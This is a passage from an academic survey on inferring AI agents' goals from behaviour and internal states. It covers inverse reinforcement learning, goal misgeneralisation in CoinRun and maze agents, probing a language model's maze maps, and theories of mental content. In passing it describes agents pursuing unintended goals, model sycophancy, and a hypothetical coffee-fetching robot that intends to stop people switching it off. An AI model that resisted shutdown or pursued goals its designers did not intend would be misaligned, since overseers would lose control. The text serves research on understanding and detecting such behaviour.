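P_π contains the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy, P_a contains the same probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy will collect from each situation. The condition therefore means that the agent could never do better by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy. If R is all zeros, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, because no other action would earn the agent more.

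Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes only the units. Adding the same amount to every situation also changes nothing if the agent's activity never ends, but in the robot's pen, where a trip stops at a charger, it would make longer trips more attractive. Amin and Singh call this harmless kind representational unidentifiability, and they include the all-zero reward in it. The kind they call experimental unidentifiability matters more. For example, a robot whose goal is to reach gaps and a robot whose goal is to reach chargers behave identically in this pen, but they would behave differently in a pen where the gap didn't lead to a charger.

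Researchers have begun applying inverse reinforcement learning to language models to recover the reward implicit in their training on human feedback. *Learning from Failures* (2025) acknowledges that infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour and tries to narrow them down by focusing on pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate. Even if this works perfectly, it recovers what the training rewarded, which may not be the model's goal.

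### A robot that hates being charged

The robot's observer has so far assumed that it chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, so an observer who sees only the policy has to work out both the planner and the reward. At least four combinations produce the robot's left turn:

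| Planner | Reward | Value of turning right | Value of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest value | pad 2, charger 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Perverse: picks the lowest value | pad −2, charger −10 | −2 | −9 |
| Indifferent: turns left whatever the reward | none | 0 | 0 |
| Short-sighted: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever move the robot in fact makes | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two robots always drive to the charger. The rational robot wants to be charged, while the perverse robot hates being charged but is so bad at getting what it wants that it always goes there. Someone who wanted to help should clear the rational robot's path and block the perverse robot's. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway.

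When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. Any such program also gives us the policy, since we can get it by feeding the reward to the planner. So no combination can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent and short-sighted combinations contain little besides the policy, which puts them among the simplest. The perverse combination is the rational one with two minus signs added, so it is about equally simple.

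Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended combination is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express a minus sign briefly. They also conjecture that for a human the intended combination is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture matters less for the robot, whose intended combination may be short, but the negated version of that combination would be just as short.

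Watching the robot in more pens wouldn't expose the perverse planner either. Changing both signs leaves its choices the same everywhere.

### Assumptions about rationality

Few people would take seriously the perverse robot, which hates charge but always seeks it, and Dennett's intentional stance excludes it by assuming that the system is rational. If a robot seeks charge in every situation, it is hard to see what the claim that it hates charge could add. But the observer assumes this rationality and doesn't infer it from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

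Assuming perfect rationality would go too far, since a chess player who loses did not necessarily want to lose. Most programs for inverse reinforcement learning use one of a few simple models of how an agent's choices depend on its reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses what happens when the model is wrong. If the model is that the agent always acts optimally, no departure from it is safe. The "Boltzmann-rational" model, on which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerates more error. A program that uses it will still find a reward with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. For the program to rank all the other policies correctly as well, the model can be wrong only about how random the agent's choices are.

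None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions. For example, an impatient robot with a discount factor of 0.5 that values the pad at 6 and the charger at 10 will turn right, because turning left is worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5 to it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the pad is worth at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the robot, and mistake its impatience for a strong liking for the pad.

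*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that, for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors about the discount factor, the environment or the observed policy can make it unsound to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate had expected an almost correct discount factor to lead to an almost correct reward. The result concerns the worst case, and small errors may often do little harm. But an observer who doesn't already know the agent's reward has no easy way to tell whether the errors are harmful.

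### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh address experimental unidentifiability by letting the observer design the environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about another square, y, that some of the shortest paths pass through. The observer can move the walls and watch the agent again. If the agent now stops at y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x.

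An observer who could set up any environment would need only a few to infer the agent's goal. First, the agent chooses between pairs of situations in a knockout tournament, until the observer has found the best and the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For example, if the robot is indifferent between the weak pad and a 20 per cent chance of the main charger (with an empty corner otherwise), the pad is worth a fifth as much as the charger. With d situations and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε).

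Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation, Amin and Singh could only move the walls of a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the true one.

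All this assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new maze, as if it already knew the layout. But a trained network usually starts out in a new environment by behaving as it learned to in the old one.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the classic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

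A moderate success rate can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59 per cent of levels, but the baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent was picking up coins that happened to lie in its way, and its small advantage could be due to its greater skill at staying alive.

The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

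A little variety in training makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was also enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to settle which goal a system learns. If the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every thousand training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the best possible score. Training that stops within a thousandth of the best score could therefore produce either a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker.

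Their remedy resembles Amin and Singh's, except that it chooses mazes to change the agent's goal, not to discover it. A second program looks for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. If the agent ignores the cheese, these will be mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so training concentrates on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst shortfall will also do nearly as well as possible in any later mix of those mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more reliable than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that sought the corner. The approach also requires a reward that is correct in the unusual mazes, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

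### Coin, end or neither

The CoinRun agent's network was the same before and after the coin moved, so even during training the agent was disposed to run past a displaced coin. This gives some support to the claim that it wanted to reach the end all along, but "the end" is only one description of what it was disposed to run towards. Langosco and colleagues also considered whether it was heading for the wall, and further tests favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the network that chose the moves had learned a direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location. If the agent's goal is whatever its reward estimates favour, that goal may differ from the one its movements suggest.

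Only the coin brought reward during learning, so someone who follows Millikan could say that the coin was the goal and that the agent makes a mistake when it runs past it. Awkwardly, an agent could then have a goal that it ignores whenever there is something else to pursue. The problem is much like the indeterminacy of the frog's "fly", but it concerns whole actions instead of a single state.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence for a third answer. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again on a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The training had not taught the agents to choose between the objects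 in these new pairs.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the rest. An agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds could therefore usually be relied on to prefer crosses to diamonds.

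The scores tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour and preferred the yellow gem. So there is no general rule for which feature an agent will pick up. Preferences also depended on earlier training. Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on a second, and if the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature less. Brown and Young fitted a simple model of these effects only to agents with one round of training, and could then predict the preferences of agents with two. However, each agent had only one training run and all had the same kind of network, so the particular preferences may not carry over to other systems.

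These results suggest that "coin" and "end" were the wrong alternatives. Training on a red cross gave an agent a set of attractions of different strengths, rather than the goal "red cross" or the goal "cross". While the coin was always at the end of the level, the agent's behaviour did not make either one its goal. Its dispositions towards new levels were definite enough to test, but there was no reason to expect them to match one of the designers' words.

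### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Another possible explanation of the CoinRun agent's behaviour is that it wanted the coin but failed to recognise one in the middle of a level. To infer a goal from an action, an observer needs to know what the agent believes.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much beliefs matter even when the observer knows the goal. They consider an AI that has a world model and always chooses the action that its model predicts will turn out best. They call the AI "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of each decision it could make there. "Grounded" here refers to the accuracy of predictions, not to what gives internal states their content.

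In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and its goal is for patients to recover. The patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

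The AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

The data cover types 1 and 4, who had good blood pressure already. The patients B cures in these two groups make up two fifths of all patients, and those A cures make up one fifth, so B leads by 0.2. For the other three fifths, the data don't show what either treatment does when blood pressure is good. If A cured all of them and B none, B's advantage would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If B cured all of them and A none, A's advantage would be −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. These are the lower bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive. An observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's lower bound were above zero, and neither is.

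Both choices are possible. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models. In one, 20 per cent of the new patients would recover on A and 80 per cent on B. In the other, 80 per cent would recover on A and 40 per cent on B. The two models agree about everything that happened in training, so nobody could tell from the AI's behaviour there which one it has learned.

The bounds are wider under more realistic assumptions. If the AI's probabilities may be slightly off (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure), the bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI aims at a proxy for recovery that is present in at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover, they are −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, both fall to −1, which is what an observer with no data would have to accept. Data from several environments tighten the bounds. The observer does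 best if the new condition was common in training, because B's lead among the patients already seen then has to outweigh only a small group of unseen ones.

The bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, however odd. A real AI is more likely to learn some of these models than others, so someone who knew how similar systems tend to generalise could often do better than the bounds. Brown and Young's predictions rely on such regularities. But the result still limits what a surprising choice can show. For example, if the medical AI starts prescribing A, that is no evidence that it has stopped aiming at recovery.

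### Which effects an agent intends

Most actions have many effects, and an agent usually intends only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a causal test for identifying the intended ones. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

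Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. This test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and to stop people switching it off on the way, because it would skip either step if the result of that step were guaranteed.

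Ward and colleagues refine the test for agents that act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own. Keeping the money would be just as good as giving it if all three benefits were guaranteed either way, but not if only one were. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, which excludes the charity's newsletter that Alice also receives.

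Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on how things look to the agent. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. An observer can't see an agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which someone changes the real environment and watches whether the agent adapts. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it adapts well to every relevant change, and if it changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. These conditions are another assumption about rationality, and the perverse robot would adapt in exactly the same way as the rational one.

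The charging robot shows how much depends on this assumption. When it turns left in its original pen, its view gets brighter and it ends up at the charger. To test whether it intends to charge, we can put a second charger, without a lamp, on the right. If its learning is switched off, the robot will keep turning left, because it can't detect an unlit charger. If we instead shine a strong enough torch from the right, it will turn right. The test then suggests that its goal is light. But if its learning is switched on, the robot may stumble on the unlit charger and gradually come to use it, while trips towards the torch bring it no charge. The same test then suggests that its goal is charge. With its learning off, the robot adapts to changes in light but not to changes in charge. A robot that wanted charge but had only a light sensor to find it would do the same.

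## Checking attributed goals against internal states

A robot that follows a torch may be seeking light, or it may be seeking charge and mistaking the torch for the lamp above its charger. Both explanations predict the same movements but attribute different beliefs to the robot, so we could choose between them if we could find out what it believes is in front of it. This assumes that the robot has beliefs, and some systems can navigate successfully without them.

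### World models recovered from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently versatile agent must contain a world model. Their theorem covers agents that act on their view of the situation and a goal they are given, such as "reach the charger, then go back through the gap". An agent is sufficiently versatile if, for every goal made of a chain of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

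Let P be the probability that an action in a given situation leads to a given result. Anyone who knows what the agent would choose for each goal can calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.8, n is 51 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.08. If n rises to 501, the limit falls to about 0.03. If δ then rises to 0.9, the error is still at most 0.08. So an agent that only sometimes completes very long tasks must still have learned a good deal about how its environment works.

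The calculation uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible results. Suppose the charging robot could take such instructions, and sometimes slips when it drives at the gap in its pen. An engineer tells it to try ten times and lets it aim for either more than six successes or at most six. A competent robot will pick whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than six", but picks "at most seven" when the engineer raises the threshold to seven, its chance of getting through on each try must be about 0.7. The robot may have no single state that represents this probability, but the engineer can infer it from the robot's choices.

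The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of an environment with finitely many situations, that it can get from any situation to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It doesn't apply to agents that only have to produce the right result with their next action. Such agents need no world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on these tasks reveals nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the original charging robot, which takes no instructions and sees its pen through one light sensor. Even a versatile agent's world model may contain little information about rare events.

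Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, while Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy can't do either. The engineer in the example knows the robot's goal only if the robot has adopted the instruction. If it has a different goal, its choices would yield a false model. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, so we have to examine its internal states to learn more.

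### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues checked an attributed goal against the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text, with one symbol for each cell, and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes were 7 to 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to dense walls. The model made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze or swapped its start and goal.

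Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it was drawn to keys or wrongly assumed that there was a door somewhere.

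The researchers tested how the model represented the maze by training probes on its internal activity just before it began to reason. Given this activity and a cell's coordinates, each probe classified the cell as a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, was right about 39 per cent of the time on 11-by-11 mazes. A non-linear probe, which can combine signals in more complicated ways, was right about 76 per cent of the time on those mazes and about 70 per cent overall. Maps made from the non-linear probe's predictions showed walls poorly and tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, although the most likely one was on average less than two steps from the real goal.

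Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 88.4 per cent in mazes with few walls to 37.4 per cent in the densest.

The decoded map provides evidence that behaviour alone could not. Suppose the goal is directly above the model, but the model moves right. If the decoded map puts the goal to the right, the better explanation is that the model is trying to reach the goal but is wrong about the goal's location. Without the map, an observer might conclude that the model isn't trying to reach the goal, or isn't trying hard. Researchers could examine the case of the useless key in the same way, by checking whether the decoded map shows a door that isn't there.

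The evidence is weaker than the 57.9 per cent suggests. There are only four possible moves, and on an open floor two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit an incorrect map by chance. A fair test would compare the decoded maps with randomly blurred ones. Also, if the decoded maps showed what the model believed, its moves should fit them better than they fit the real mazes, but about 87 per cent of its moves were right in the real mazes and 82.5 per cent on the decoded maps. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to choosing only the single most likely cell for the goal and for the model. When they allowed several candidate cells, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real mazes did, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

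### Readable states and used states

Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could find a state that the system never uses. The network that predicts Othello moves might have stored only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during training and work out the board from that list. Only the probe would then represent the board. The researchers ruled this out for the Othello network by editing its activity.

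The same check was much less successful in the mazes. Arghal and colleagues took activity from runs in which the goal or the model was in a different position and copied it into the current run. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the places in the text where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer, either at the symbols of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything at the symbols of the maze is close to showing the model a different maze, so we learn little from it about the decoded map. The model may still use a map that is spread over many layers, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

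The probes' accuracy also changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. Another probe, which tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity, got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the next five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard because moves in a maze often repeat, but the results suggest that the model had at least a rough plan before it wrote one out.

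These probes all read where the goal square is or what the model will do next, but not whether the model wants to reach the square. The researchers assumed it did when they worked out the best moves on its map. Floreano and Mondada's robot had the same map of its pen whether it was heading for the charger or keeping away, and a model told to avoid the goal square might have the same map of the maze as one trying to reach it.

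### Classifiers for goal-directedness

A probe might instead learn to recognise goal-directedness itself. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with different ways of generating a policy. One is to choose every action at random. Another is to invent a reward function and find a nearly optimal policy for it. In a third, only a few situations carry reward, which should favour policies that look far ahead. A policy's score is the ratio

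G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed method) / P(π | less goal-directed method)

If both methods supply equally many policies, a classifier can estimate this ratio. For example, if the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of coming from the more goal-directed method, the estimated ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

In 10,000 small artificial worlds, the best clue to a policy's score was how many of its actions left the agent where it already was, and policies with few such actions scored higher. Xu and Rivera then trained copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, further on mathematics problems. Training scored the prediction of every token for some copies and of a single random token in each text for others, which was meant to resemble rare reward. A classifier using the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart. It also worked on copies trained on other problems, and placed copies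 scored on ten tokens in between.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier learns from examples its designers chose, and that there is no exact criterion for checking its classifications. Xu and Rivera themselves acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are really goal-directed. The objection is strong against the language-model experiment. Scoring fewer tokens makes feedback rarer, but every copy was still learning to predict a fixed text, which on Butlin's view gives none of them a goal. The classifier evidently detects something consistent, but it may be detecting only how much feedback a copy received.

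Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals have a recognisable internal form, since two systems could seek cheese by completely different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because a network's connection strengths determine how it sorts any input. Someone could probably identify its task by running it on a few examples, so the classifiers failed to find information that was there. Sorting points into two groups is also a doubtful example of having a goal.

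In a 2024 study, El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, regardless of what the task led to. An animal might therefore be able to reach a goal by representing its progress, without any internal state that represents the goal itself. This would make it harder to confirm an attributed goal by looking for such a state.

### Beliefs, desires and thought logs

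In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious programme of building a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's most important propositional attitudes as they arise. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. An entry for a chess program might record that it aims to win, is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move will win, and therefore aims to make that move.

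It matters whether an entry is a belief or a goal, because believing that a war has started is very different from aiming to start one. Current methods rarely make this distinction. One common method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The feature relates to the bridge but is neither a belief nor a desire about it. Another feature is active when the model flatters its user, but as Chalmers points out, a model can be sycophantic without aiming to be, just as a person can.

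Goals are particularly difficult to probe for. To train a probe, researchers need examples labeled with the right answers. They can check whether a square on an Othello board is empty, but to label a system's goals they would already have to know them. A second difficulty is that probes detect what information a state carries, as Chalmers notes, but whether a state is a desire seems to depend on how the system uses it.

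Chalmers understands attitudes broadly enough that a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal that it be at 70. This avoids having to decide whether AI systems have minds, but it also means that a system needs much less to count as having a goal. Chalmers also accepts that content may depend on a system's surroundings, in which case producing a thought log would require facts about the environment as well as the network.

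### Why internal readings need behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers can't identify a system's attitudes by looking only inside it. Suppose a probe separates true sentences from false ones using a language model's activity. This is another case of the disjunction problem, because the probe might be detecting which sentences the model believes or only which ones experts widely accept, and the two sets largely overlap.

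Even if the probe tracks what the model treats as true, the model may accept a claim without believing it. Someone with a plane to catch may plan as if the train will be late, even though they would bet on it being on time on a day when nothing depended on it. Because acceptance varies with the stakes while belief should respond to evidence, an experimenter has to vary both and see what the system does to tell them apart.

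Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish, which sense objects using an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's brains using signals that covered the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey disturb only a small part of the field, while broad signals mostly come from other fish. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

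Friedman and Duede's argument is best read as a limit on what a probe can establish. A probe may show that a model has a state that carries information about the goal square, but only the state's effects across many situations can show whether it works as a belief, an assumption or an aim. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss internal evidence, and their argument doesn't show that behaviour is enough, because behaviour alone can't reveal that a robot hates charge if it always seeks it.

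### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models clearly have internal representations, but they are much less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. They aren't much troubled by a text-only model's lack of a body, since a person who could act only by writing could still want things.

They consider instability the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a request can completely change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. Another is that the model pursues a single goal, such as pleasing the user, in every conversation.

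The first reply works only if behaviour is stable *within* a conversation, which experimenters can test by rewording a request halfway through. The second reply would be too easy to defend if behaviour were the only evidence, because almost anything a chatbot writes might please someone, but internal evidence could help. If the goal is to please, the model should represent what the user would like to hear, and changing that representation should change the answer even when the facts stay the same.

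Coding agents are better candidates for having goals than chatbots. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, so it is natural to explain their steps by an aim. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open, because a user sets the aim, each session starts afresh, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The first two reasons seem weak, since a goal can come from someone else and can be short-lived. The patchwork is a better reason for doubt, and the useless key may be a small example of it.

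### When a decoded state represents a goal

Suppose that researchers decode a state in the maze model that reliably matches the location of the goal square. The state might be about that square without representing it as something to reach. Theories of content differ on what each would take:

| Theory | For the state to be about the square | For it to represent the square as a goal |
|---|---|---|
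| O'Regan and Noë's laws of sensation and movement | it prepares the model for how its view of the maze will change as it moves | the laws don't supply this, since they are the same for approaching and avoiding |
| Grush's readiness to act | it sets the details of any move that depends on where the square is | the model must also have selected approach as its type of action |
| Bickhard's indications | the model expects certain moves to lead there, and can detect that they haven't | the model selects moves because of that expectation |
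| Dretske's and Millikan's learning histories | training kept the state because it matched the square, or because its users needed the square to be there | training kept the state because it led the model to bring about what the state specifies |
| Structural correspondence | relations among the model's states match the maze, and its processing depends on them | the theory needs a further account of what the state is for |
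| Dennett's intentional stance | no particular state is necessary | reaching the square explains the model's behaviour well across many mazes |

The maze study comes closest to meeting the structural requirement in the middle column, but without a successful intervention, it hasn't shown that the model's processing depends on the map. The historical requirement is hard to apply because the model probably never trained on these mazes. Any relevant function would have to be more general, such as bringing about whatever the instructions describe.

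Researchers have found states that might have such a function. A "function vector" is a pattern of activity that a model forms after seeing a few examples of a task. When researchers insert this pattern in another context, the model carries out the task there. Friedman and Duede report Williams's view that these patterns plausibly have the function of making something happen, as intentions do, but that it is less clear whether they commit the model to a plan. In the terms used here, a function vector may have imperative content, such as "give the opposite of this word". A goal must also govern a series of actions and persist when the route to it changes.

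An experimenter could look for such a state by giving the model the same maze twice, once with instructions to reach a key and once with instructions to reach a flag. The model's map of the maze should stay the same, but a state that specifies its goal should differ. If the experimenter then switched that state, the model should head for the other target and find its way around new walls, but still answer correctly when asked where the key and the flag are. If its answers changed too, the experimenter would probably have altered a belief. A model that passed would satisfy most of the theories in the table, although Butlin would still ask whether it had learned from the effects of its own actions or only from copying another system's moves.
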